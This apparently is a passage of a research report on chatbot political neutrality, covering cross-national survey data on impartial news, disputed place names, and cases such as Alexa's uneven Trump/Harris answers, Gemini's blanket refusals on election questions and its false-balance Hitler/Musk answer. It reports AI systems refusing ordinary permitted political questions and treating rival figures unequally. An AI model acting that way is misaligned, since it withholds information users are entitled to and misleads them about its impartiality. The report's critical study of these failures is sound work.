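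## Differences between countries and languages

The two large studies in which readers judged AI answers recruited only Americans. People in other countries might not expect a chatbot to be neutral, or might expect it but disagree with Americans about which answers are neutral. Surveys about the news show fairly well what people expect, but there is much less evidence on how they judge AI answers.

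### What people want from the news

Pew Research Center's *Publics Globally Want Unbiased News Coverage* (2018) surveyed 41,953 people in 38 countries on whether a news organisation may ever favour one political party over others when reporting the news. In the median country, 75% said this was never acceptable and 20% said it sometimes was. Americans (78%) were close to the median, while Spaniards (89%) and Greeks (88%) were stricter. At least 30% accepted favouring a side in only five countries, which Nairobi Business Monthly lists as Israel, India, the Philippines, South Korea and Colombia.

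That question covers only a minimal kind of neutrality, since a newspaper could favour no party and still campaign against the death penalty. The *Digital News Report 2021*, from Oxford University's Reuters Institute, covers harder questions about how outlets should report on social and political issues. For each one, respondents chose between two statements or said they didn't know. The table shows the percentage who chose the more neutral statement.

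| News outlets should... | Germany | Brazil | UK | US | All markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect a range of views and let people decide | 77 | 74 | 76 | 69 | 74 |
| Give equal time to all sides | 68 | 78 | 68 | 65 | 72 |
| Try to be neutral on every issue | 68 | 56 | 53 | 57 | 66 |
| The same, people on the left only | 58 | 49 | 39 | 40 | |
| The same, people on the right only | 82 | 64 | 69 | 82 | |

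The alternatives were that outlets should argue for the views they think best, that they should give less time to sides with a weaker argument, and that on some issues neutrality makes no sense.

Support for equal time was highest in Brazil, but 37% of Brazilians also said that neutrality makes no sense on some issues, a larger share than in the other three countries. The British figure for neutrality is the lowest partly because 18% of Britons said they didn't know. Among people who gave an opinion, 60% of Brazilians wanted neutrality on every issue, compared with 65% of Britons, 69% of Americans and 76% of Germans.

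Outside Brazil, people's politics made more difference than their nationality. The gap between left and right was 42 percentage points in the United States, while the largest gap between any two of the four countries was 15. Stray and colleagues found that liberals approved of balanced AI answers slightly less than default ones. The obvious explanation is that the defaults leaned left, but some liberals may value balance less. These figures are also consistent with some people on the British left valuing balance less.

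Support for neutrality looks weaker when people say what they prefer for themselves. The Reuters Institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?* reports that in 2026, 45% of respondents preferred news from sources without a particular point of view, 22% preferred sources that share their view and 15% preferred sources that challenge it. In Germany, almost two-thirds preferred sources that don't promote an opinion, according to Leibniz-HBI's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing*. But in seven of the 48 markets, including several populous countries in the Global South, the most popular choice was news that shares the respondent's view.

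In countries where more people rely mainly on social media for news, fewer people wanted news without a point of view. This preference was also slightly weaker in more polarised countries. These correlations across countries don't show that social media causes the difference. They suggest that, if people want the same thing from a chatbot as from the news, a chatbot that never takes sides will disappoint more people in some countries than in others. But someone who enjoys a partisan newspaper might still want a neutral answer from a chatbot.

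### Who thinks the coverage is unfair

In the median country in Pew's survey, only 52% of people said their news media did a good job of reporting political issues fairly. People in Spain, Greece and South Korea were among the most critical. Nearly everyone in Spain and Greece objected to news media favouring a political party, while an unusually large minority in South Korea accepted it. High standards therefore can't be the only reason people complain of bias.

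Pew also compared supporters of each country's governing parties with everyone else. In most countries with a gap, government supporters were more satisfied with the media. In Sweden, for example, 82% of them thought the media covered politics fairly, against 58% of other people. The United States was one of the few exceptions. Republicans were in power at the time but were less satisfied than other Americans by 34 points, the largest gap in the survey. Pew concludes that satisfaction with the media depends more on whether people support the governing party than on whether they are on the left or right.

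This finding may not apply to chatbots. Some countries' media do favour the government, so readers who say so may be right, whereas an American chatbot company has less reason to please the Swedish government. Still, the finding suggests that not every complaint should be classed as left or right. For example, some Indians object to chatbots' answers about the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

The clearest signs of a hostile media effect outside the United States come from Japan, Brazil and Spain. In a Reuters Institute survey, people on the left and people on the right in these countries were both more likely to say that the news covered their political views unfairly than fairly. In the United States, 75% of people on the right said their views got unfair coverage and 16% said fair, while on the left 34% said unfair and 51% said fair. In Britain, the complaint was more common on the left.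 So right-wing users won't necessarily be the ones who object to chatbots in every country. The questions were about news in general, though, so the survey can't show two sides reacting to the same report, as the Beirut experiment did.

People also differ over which views deserve a hearing. The Reuters Institute's *Impartiality unpacked* (2021) drew on focus groups and interviews with 52 people in Brazil, Germany, the UK and the US. A left-leaning Brazilian woman thought opponents of vaccination should not get the same space as campaigns for it, because the science had settled the question. A left-leaning German woman wanted the opponents' opinions reported, saying "You have to acknowledge its presence." Many of the Germans would exclude views that violate the constitution, and one gave Holocaust denial, a crime in Germany, as an example. These answers illustrate how people's limits differ,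 but the sample is too small to support conclusions about whole countries.

A companion study, the Reuters Institute's *The relevance of impartial news in a polarised world*, found that engaged news users recognised the risk of false balance but worried even more about viewpoints being silenced. If they feel the same about chatbots, a refusal will bother them more than a balanced answer that includes a weak argument.

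### Where the middle lies

An answer that is moderate in one country can lean to one side in another, because the range of opinion is different. An answer with one paragraph for the death penalty and one against it would look ordinary in the United States or Japan, which both still execute people. Every member of the European Union has abolished the death penalty, and Germany did so in its constitution. A German reader might reasonably ask why a chatbot is reopening the question, and think that it leans towards execution.

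An answer that recommends funding health care through a mix of private insurance and public programmes is moderate in the United States. In Britain, where the main parties support a tax-funded health service, the same answer would look like a proposal from the right.

The rule that an answer with room for four positions must represent any like-minded quarter of the population also gives different results in different places. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the people in one country favour the death penalty and 15% do in another. The rule guarantees supporters a place in the first country's answer but not in the second's. A company would have to decide which country's population to count, and the choice isn't obvious when the user is an emigrant or asks about another country's laws.

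The number of sides varies too. American tests of even-handedness usually compare two, but several parties compete in most European elections and often govern in coalitions. An answer about pensions could treat left and right equally but still leave out a party that a tenth of voters support.

*Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) provides some evidence on how much the political middle varies within Europe by comparing ChatGPT's answers with those of European survey respondents. People who gave the same answers as ChatGPT placed themselves, on average, 2.84 points further left than ChatGPT placed itself. The gap was similar across regions, from 2.48 in Scandinavia and Iceland to 2.92 in the rest of central and northern Europe. These respondents placed themselves further left than ChatGPT did in every country, but in Greece, Croatia, Montenegro and Romania the gap was not statistically distinguishable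 from zero, which might reflect different politics or noisy estimates.

The gap varied more by topic than by region. It was 4.08 on the environment and close to zero on the size of government. ChatGPT's average lean therefore seems fairly consistent across Europe, although the average could hide a large regional difference on a single question. The study also relied on where people place themselves, and no participant judged which way an answer leaned.

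### Words that take a side

Sometimes a text has to choose between disputed names. Britain governs the Falkland Islands, and Argentina claims them under the name Islas Malvinas. "Malvinas" is also the normal word in Spanish, in Spain as well as Argentina. A chatbot that uses it may just be writing ordinary Spanish, but a British user who reads the answer in translation could take the name as support for Argentina's claim. The United Nations prints both names, which is clumsy but fair to both governments.

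Using a neutral name doesn't always help. South Korea controls a group of islets that it calls Dokdo and that Japan claims as Takeshima. English has a third name, the Liancourt Rocks. South Korea's government denies that there is any territorial dispute, so a Korean reader may object that an answer treats a settled question as open if it uses the third name or sets out both countries' cases. A Japanese reader might find the same answer balanced. Whether the Korean reader's complaint of false balance is justified depends on the merits of the territorial claim, which no survey of readers can settle.

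Avoiding a word can also look partisan. The BBC does not call Hamas terrorists, although it reports that the British government and others do. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, critics, including British ministers, took this as siding with Hamas. The BBC said the practice was impartial because its job is not to tell audiences whom to condemn.

The BBC defines impartiality as "reflecting all sides of arguments and not favouring any side", which the Reuters Institute quotes as an example of how easy the idea is to define. But that definition doesn't settle whether to use the word "terrorist". Attributing the word to governments tells readers who uses it and lets them judge for themselves. The critics thought the word accurately described people who had massacred civilians, and that attributing it made a fact look like an opinion. Some also inferred sympathy for the attackers from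 the omission, much as Silver and Shaw's participants inferred disagreement from silence.

The omission also stood out because British law classes Hamas as a terrorist organisation. In a country whose government doesn't, people would be more likely to notice if a broadcaster used the word "terrorist". A chatbot that uses the same wording everywhere will therefore seem partisan to some people. If it varies its wording by language or country, fewer people will object to the answer they get, but users who compare answers can accuse it of telling each audience what it wants to hear.

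Even people who share a language may disagree about what an acceptable answer is. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated how culturally appropriate AI answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers examined the 50 answers that divided raters most, and each had received both a 1 and a 5. Raters disagreed, among other things, about whether a refusal was an evasion. Because these were the most divisive answers, they don't show how common such splits are, and cultural appropriateness is not the same as political neutrality. But a company that translates its rules into Arabic can't assume that Arabic speakers will agree on them.

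### What people outside the United States say about AI answers

AI companies and researchers have collected many opinions from other countries, but mostly about which answers people like. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, each ranked four answers to at least five prompts by preference. OpenAI then had GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, and the two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on OpenAI's principle of objectivity, but political content was one of the areas where disagreements clustered.

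OpenAI doesn't break these results down by country, so agreement could differ widely between countries. If it were 90% among the Americans and 75% among everyone else, the overall figure would still be 80%. All the participants could read English, so they were probably more familiar with American debates than their neighbours were.

PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, covers more countries. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes it as a record of preferences in value-laden conversations that people from 75 countries had with AI in English. The details the paper lists about participants include religion, education and country of residence, but not political leaning. Without political leaning, researchers can compare countries but can't tell whether the left and the right within a country saw the same answer differently.

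The Community Alignment dataset includes languages other than English. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), professional translators translated 1,146 English prompts, and people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the answers they preferred. The dataset is therefore better suited to comparing countries. However, the researchers told the model that wrote the answers to represent diverse values, so people were often choosing between different outlooks rather than judging neutrality.

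Surveys that ask about "bias" also need careful reading. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans and found weaker support in Germany for reducing bias in AI. The survey asked about fairness, such as countering stereotypes and correcting the underrepresentation of some groups, so the result doesn't mean that Germans care less about political neutrality. Many American conservatives would regard that kind of fairness as a political aim in itself. People in both countries supported accuracy and safety most strongly.

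Voting-advice tools are more relevant to the question because people use them to compare parties. Germany's official one, Wahl-O-Mat, recorded 14.8 million uses before the 2024 European Parliament election. For *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), Zhu, Hartland and colleagues had 331 Germans try a chatbot built on GPT-4o before the same election. The chatbot answered questions, asked for the user's view on ten policy statements and ranked the parties by how well they matched those views.

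Here people did judge the answers, and the survey covered whether the answers favoured particular parties. But Zhu and colleagues report that people distrusted the chatbot mainly because language models get facts wrong and because it didn't disclose its sources or training. Most participants were willing to use a similar chatbot again. The sample leaned left, averaging 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, so it is weak evidence of how conservative Germans would react. The chatbot also named the parties that suited each user, which people may find easier to accept than an answer that doesn't favour any party.

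Three of the 54 scenarios in Vetto's benchmark of long conversations concern Brazil's 2026 presidential election. Only AI judges, not human readers, assessed the answers in these scenarios. Extra rules for them required a model to cover the economic positions of President Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro in comparable depth, to point out that a forced choice between the two is a false one, and to give a principled reason if it declined to endorse anybody. Both Claude models followed the forced-choice rule every time. Grok 4.3 never did, and in one conversation it replied with Bolsonaro's name.

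The totals Vetto reports allow only nine judgements per model across all three rules, so "every time" probably means three times. The rule is also debatable. Brazil elects its president in two rounds, and if those two candidates reached the second, the choice between them would be real. A voter might then find a lecture about false dichotomies evasive. Brazilians of different political views would be the right people to ask, but they weren't consulted for the benchmark.

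No published study seems to have shown the same AI answer to people in several countries and asked them which side it favours. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports identical experiments in the United States and Britain, with about 1,800 people in each, on how voters react when campaigns use AI to contact them. Researchers could do the same with balanced answers and the statements that Stray and colleagues used.

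Studies of these differences would need to separate the effect of country from that of language, because translating an answer changes the text. Spaniards and Argentines could read the same Spanish answer about the Falklands, so that any difference in how they judged it came from the readers. Indians fluent in both Hindi and English could be randomly assigned to read an answer in one of the two languages, which would show how much their judgments depend on the wording.

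## Answers about politicians and other disputed public figures

A company can check whether its chatbot treats both sides of the death penalty debate equally by asking it for an essay on each side. Questions about people, such as "Is Donald Trump a good president?", are harder to pair because they have no direct opposite. The nearest substitute is the same question about a rival like Kamala Harris or Joe Biden, which users can easily try themselves by changing the name.

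Comparisons of a chatbot's answers about different politicians are hard to interpret, because no two politicians have the same record. If a chatbot calls Abraham Lincoln a good president but won't say so of Andrew Johnson, a Democrat whom historians usually rank near the bottom, that isn't evidence of bias against Democrats. Identical answers about two people can even be unfair if their records differ. For contested figures, meaning people living or dead about whom the public is divided along political lines, the two sides disagree about which differences in record should count.

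Anthropic's Paired Prompts method could match a request to praise a politician with a request to criticise him, but that wouldn't test how the model answers someone who just asks what it thinks of him.

### What the companies' rules cover

The companies publish less about named people than about topics. One of the traits Anthropic uses in training says that Claude should explain perspectives on subjects including political parties without taking sides. In another, Claude promises not to write rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views or serve as political advertising.

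Claude can still help political campaigns, for example by helping a candidate's staff write a leaflet, but it shouldn't volunteer a view on whether to vote for her. Anthropic tested its models for the 2026 elections with 300 harmful requests, such as ones for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as ones for campaign content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%.

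OpenAI is stricter about campaign material. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) forbids using OpenAI's products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use ChatGPT for internal briefings, planning and everyday writing. When voters ask about politics, OpenAI relies on its general rule that ChatGPT should be objective by default.

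Google used to take the simplest approach and refuse to answer. In March 2024 it began blocking Gemini from answering questions about candidates and parties in countries with elections that year, according to The Guardian's *Google's AI Chatbot Gemini Restricts Election-Related Queries* (2024). Gemini kept refusing many such questions after OpenAI and Anthropic had moved towards fuller answers, according to AIChief's *Google Maintains Strict Limits on Gemini's Political Responses*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) sets out Google's plan for Gemini to provide polling places, registration deadlines and live results. The plan doesn't specify whether Gemini may discuss the candidates' merits.

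None of these three election plans has a specific rule on ranking presidents or joking about a named politician. Anthropic's published system prompts from 2025 told Claude to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures, which would rule out most jokes about politicians of any party. Otherwise, the companies' general rules cover such requests, and the model has to infer what even-handedness requires.

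### Refusing for one rival but not the other

In September 2024 a woman filmed herself asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why she should vote for Trump. Alexa replied that it could not "provide content that promotes a specific political party or a specific candidate". When she asked the same question about Harris, Alexa praised her "proven track record of accomplishments". The video drew millions of views, according to The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024), and Trump's spokesman, Steven Cheung, accused Amazon of election interference. In a letter to Amazon published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Senator Lindsey Graham wrote that many conservatives saw the episode as "exhibit A" of bias at technology companies.

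Amazon said the answers were errors that should never have happened. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* gives a fuller explanation, based on one unnamed source familiar with Amazon's briefing of congressional staff. According to the source, Amazon had set up fixed refusals for questions about Trump and Biden but not for Harris, because few users were asking about her. In the 43 days after she entered the race, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for Harris 225 times. Without a fixed refusal, Alexa generated an answer about Harris. The Washington Post traced the problem to a language model that Amazon had added to make Alexa more accurate.

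If that explanation is right, the complaint was still fair, though nobody at Amazon decided to favour Harris. Alexa's refusal about Trump was neutral by itself, but it became partisan in effect because Alexa promoted Harris when asked about her. The block was also narrow, since another widely viewed post showed Alexa listing reasons *not* to vote for Trump.

Amazon blocked the answer about Harris within two hours after the video appeared and later added refusals for questions about all candidates. Cheung asked whether the company would have caught the error if nobody had posted it. With five questions a day about Harris, Amazon might not have noticed for some time.

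Google faced a similar complaint in India in February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini described Modi as "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". The South China Morning Post reported that the user's screenshots showed no similar answer when he asked about Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An Indian minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the incident broke Indian law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini might be unreliable on political topics.

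Gemini had attributed the charge of fascism against Modi to experts without endorsing it, much as the BBC attributes the word "terrorist" to governments. That looks less neutral if Gemini does it for only one leader. The three men aren't rivals, and different answers could be justified if experts have written different things about them. But plenty of critics have called Trump a fascist too, so it's hard to see why Gemini should have reported the accusation only against Modi.

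Google's restriction on election questions reached India the following month. The complaint about Modi can't have been the original reason, because Google had announced plans to limit such answers in December 2023.

Two examples from 2026 also involve unequal treatment. One is GPT-6 Luna's uneven handling of the Republican and Democratic emails to a neighbour. In the other, Gemini reportedly named several Republican senators, including Tom Cotton and Marsha Blackburn, but no Democrats, as having broken hate-speech rules. The source is *Google Gemini AI Accused of Political Bias in Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Whether that was unfair depends on the prompt and on what the senators had said. Either way, Gemini was making an accusation, so the case is weak evidence of how people see neutral answers.

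### Treating an easy comparison as a hard one

Also in February 2024, the American pollster Nate Silver posted Gemini's answer to the question "Who negatively impacted society more, Elon tweeting memes or Hitler?" According to BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock*, Gemini replied that it wasn't possible to say. It noted that critics had called Musk's tweets insensitive and that Hitler's actions had led to millions of deaths, then left the decision to each individual. Another screenshot showed a similar answer about whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm.

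This is a clear case of false balance, because Gemini had the relevant facts but did not draw the obvious conclusion. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall treats it as a warning against pursuing neutrality regardless of the consequences, and wants companies to document when a model defaults to neutrality and when it states a conclusion.

Why anyone saw the answer as partisan is less obvious, since Democrats and Republicans agree about Hitler. One reason is that Musk was already a prominent critic of the left, so an even answer seemed to treat a man many conservatives admired as comparable to Hitler. Another user claimed that Gemini called a comparison between Hitler and Barack Obama "inappropriate" but one between Hitler and Musk "complex". If Gemini did so consistently, the sign of partisanship was its different treatment of the two comparisons, rather than the evenness of its answer about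 Musk.

Days earlier, Google had suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures and sometimes refused to depict white people. Fortune (2024) reported on a leaked memo in which chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias". People who had seen those images already had a reason to suspect that the next strange answer was politically motivated. Musk, who promoted the criticism, also owned a competing chatbot.

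Google said publicly that Gemini "may not always be accurate or reliable" and that it was fixing inappropriate responses. The Wall Street Journal's *Google Mired in Controversy Over AI Chatbot Push* (2024) reported that the company had no comment specifically on the Hitler and Stalin answers. A former Google employee told the newspaper that rival chatbots could produce similar answers to the same prompts.

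### Refusals that covered everyone

Amazon eventually fixed this by refusing for every candidate. If people see even-handedness itself as partisan, a refusal like that should still draw complaints. Clear examples of this are hard to find, because in the other disputes the AI either treated people differently or gave an even answer that was plainly wrong.

Gemini's response to a question about the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024 is a possible example. When Fox News Digital asked about the shooting, Gemini replied, "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now." Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* explained that the refusal followed from a Google rule, which covered politicians of every party. But a user who didn't know the rule would have seen only that Google's chatbot wouldn't discuss an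 attack on Trump. Gemini also withheld undisputed facts, which is different from declining to judge him. However, the online criticism that Fox Business described was about Google's search results on the shooting, so this example is weak evidence that people saw the chatbot's refusal as partisan.

In June 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the conservative advocacy group Media Research Center, asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI ranked Trump worst, Grok and DeepSeek ranked him best, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer. In July Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers by presenting biased answers as neutral fact, and demanded internal documents.

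In a letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) said that Copilot had put Trump "dead last", but in the test he cited, Copilot had refused to rank anyone. The Missouri Attorney General's Office press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, named only the other three chatbots as ranking Trump last, yet still listed Copilot among those that gave "deeply misleading answers". Bailey's staff may have judged the refusal misleading, or they may have made a mistake. The letter supports the second explanation, because its complaint is about a ranking.

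The question leaves little room for balance, since a ranking has to put somebody last. It is also ambiguous, because presidents can be compared in several ways. Bailey pointed to Trump's support for Israel and his Jewish relatives, but a chatbot could also compare how presidents responded to antisemitic supporters, or how many attacks on Jews took place during their terms. A balanced answer might have described each president's record on several such measures without ranking anyone.

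Platformer reported in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment or didn't reply. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that a state can't use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change how a company's product ranks a president. The threat still gives companies a reason to prefer refusals, even though Microsoft received a letter despite refusing.

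The clearest complaint about a failure to take sides came that October, after Trump helped to mediate a deal between Israel and Hamas. MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked five chatbots whether the left should stop calling him an antisemite and a fascist, and objected that none "outright condemned" the labels. The group apparently saw declining to condemn an insult as siding with the people who used it. It accused Copilot, Gemini and Grok of actively backing the labels, so the complaint about neutrality applies most directly to the other two.

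Even this doesn't show that the chatbots were even-handed. To find out, someone would have to ask them whether the right should stop calling a prominent Democrat a communist. If they declined to condemn that label too, the complaint would be a good example of someone taking consistent neutrality for hostility.

### How much a viral answer can show

A screenshot shows at most that a chatbot gave an answer once. When reporters at The Wall Street Journal tried the Hitler and Stalin questions on the paid version of Gemini, they couldn't reproduce the answers. The screenshots may still have been real, since other users had reported similar replies and Google may already have changed the model. The evidence about Alexa is much stronger because Amazon admitted the error, but even Alexa's answers depended on the device. A reporter who asked an Echo Show why to vote for Trump heard the date of the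 2020 election, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote*.

Models also change without notice. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put the same questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They found lasting shifts in the answers around 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, and could trace only the last to a known update, to GPT-4o. On 24 September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how people on different incomes would vote. A day later it still declined, but added that poorer voters might lean Democratic. Two users comparing screenshots from those days could easily have suspected that Claude was treating them differently.

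Viral cases also can't show how common a problem is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot treats two rivals unequally in one of every 1,000 comparisons and favours each party in half of those. If 200,000 people try a comparison, about 100 will see their own side come off worse and 100 will see it come off better. Hardly anybody will post an answer that treats both rivals the same. If chatbot users, like the partisans in the Israeli experiment, mind bias most when it hurts their own side, Republicans and Democrats will each mostly share the answers that hurt their own party. Each party could then collect dozens of genuine examples from a chatbot with no average lean.

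### Tests that swap the names

A systematic test avoids some of these problems by asking the same question about many people and reporting all the answers. In July 2025, MRC Free Speech America asked seven chatbots to answer in one word whether each of 25 leaders was a good president, or the equivalent for their title. NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* (2025), published by the same advocacy group, reports that ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI answered "No" for Trump. The other four used words such as "controversial", "subjective" or "divisive".

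Meta AI said "No" only to Trump, and not to Stalin or Mao. ChatGPT said "No" to Stalin but called Mao "complex". Grok said "No" to every left-of-centre leader on the list, which suggests a lean to the right, although it also said "No" to Trump.

The group complained mainly about the chatbots that condemned Trump and was milder about the non-committal ones. It remarked that Claude, Copilot and Gemini seemed to be trying to protect themselves from any appearance of bias. The group was looking for hostility to Trump, yet it minded "controversial" much less than "No", which is some evidence that neutral answers annoy partisans less than hostile ones do.

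This is a crude test of bias, though. A one-word limit makes a balanced answer impossible, and Meta AI did go on to explain that opinions differ. NewsBusters doesn't report how often each chatbot repeated its answer. Above all, the leaders have very different records, so a fair observer wouldn't describe them all with the same word. The comparison with Stalin works because almost everyone agrees that he was worse than Trump, but there is no such agreement about how Trump compares with Biden.

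Cen and colleagues ran a much larger test. They asked which 2024 candidate was the most "trustworthy", "divisive", "competent" and so on, then had GPT-4o mini score how well each response matched five possible answers: Trump, Harris, Biden, somebody else, or unsure. If T, H, B, O and U are those scores, then

refusal rate = (O + U) / (T + H + B + O + U)

Trump's share = T / (T + H + B)

As an invented example, suppose a model answers that it can't judge who is most divisive, but adds that critics often name Trump. GPT-4o mini might score this answer 0.6 for Trump, 0.1 each for Harris and Biden, 0 for somebody else and 0.8 for unsure. The refusal rate is then 0.8 / 1.6 = 50%, and Trump's share is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. The method can therefore detect a hint in an answer that formally declines to choose. It also counts naming a minor candidate as a refusal, so the refusal rate is only approximate.

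The average refusal rate was above 40% for every trait. When the models did favour a name, they tended to link Trump with "divisive", "corrupt" and "charismatic", and Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". Trump and Harris scored about equally on "competent", "trustworthy" and "weak".

Models declined more often to say who was "weak" or "incompetent" than who was "divisive". Cen and colleagues suspect that developers had trained them to be careful about weakness because of the debate over Biden's health. A rule like that applies equally to every politician, but in 2024 critics often called Biden weak and Trump divisive. A model that avoids questions about weakness more than questions about divisiveness will spare Biden more criticism than Trump, and Trump's supporters might reasonably notice this.

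These models are now old, and Cen and colleagues used them through developers' interfaces instead of the apps most people use, so any election restrictions built into the apps would not have shown up. The researchers also did not ask voters what they thought of the answers.

To rule out differences in politicians' records, researchers could invent a senator, give the model a full account of her career, and change only her party. If the model then praised the Democrat and declined to assess the Republican, her record couldn't be the reason. Supporters of both parties could read the answers and say which side the answers favoured. This test would catch a model that responds to party labels, but it couldn't settle whether an answer about a real politician such as Trump or Modi is fair, because that depends on what he has done.
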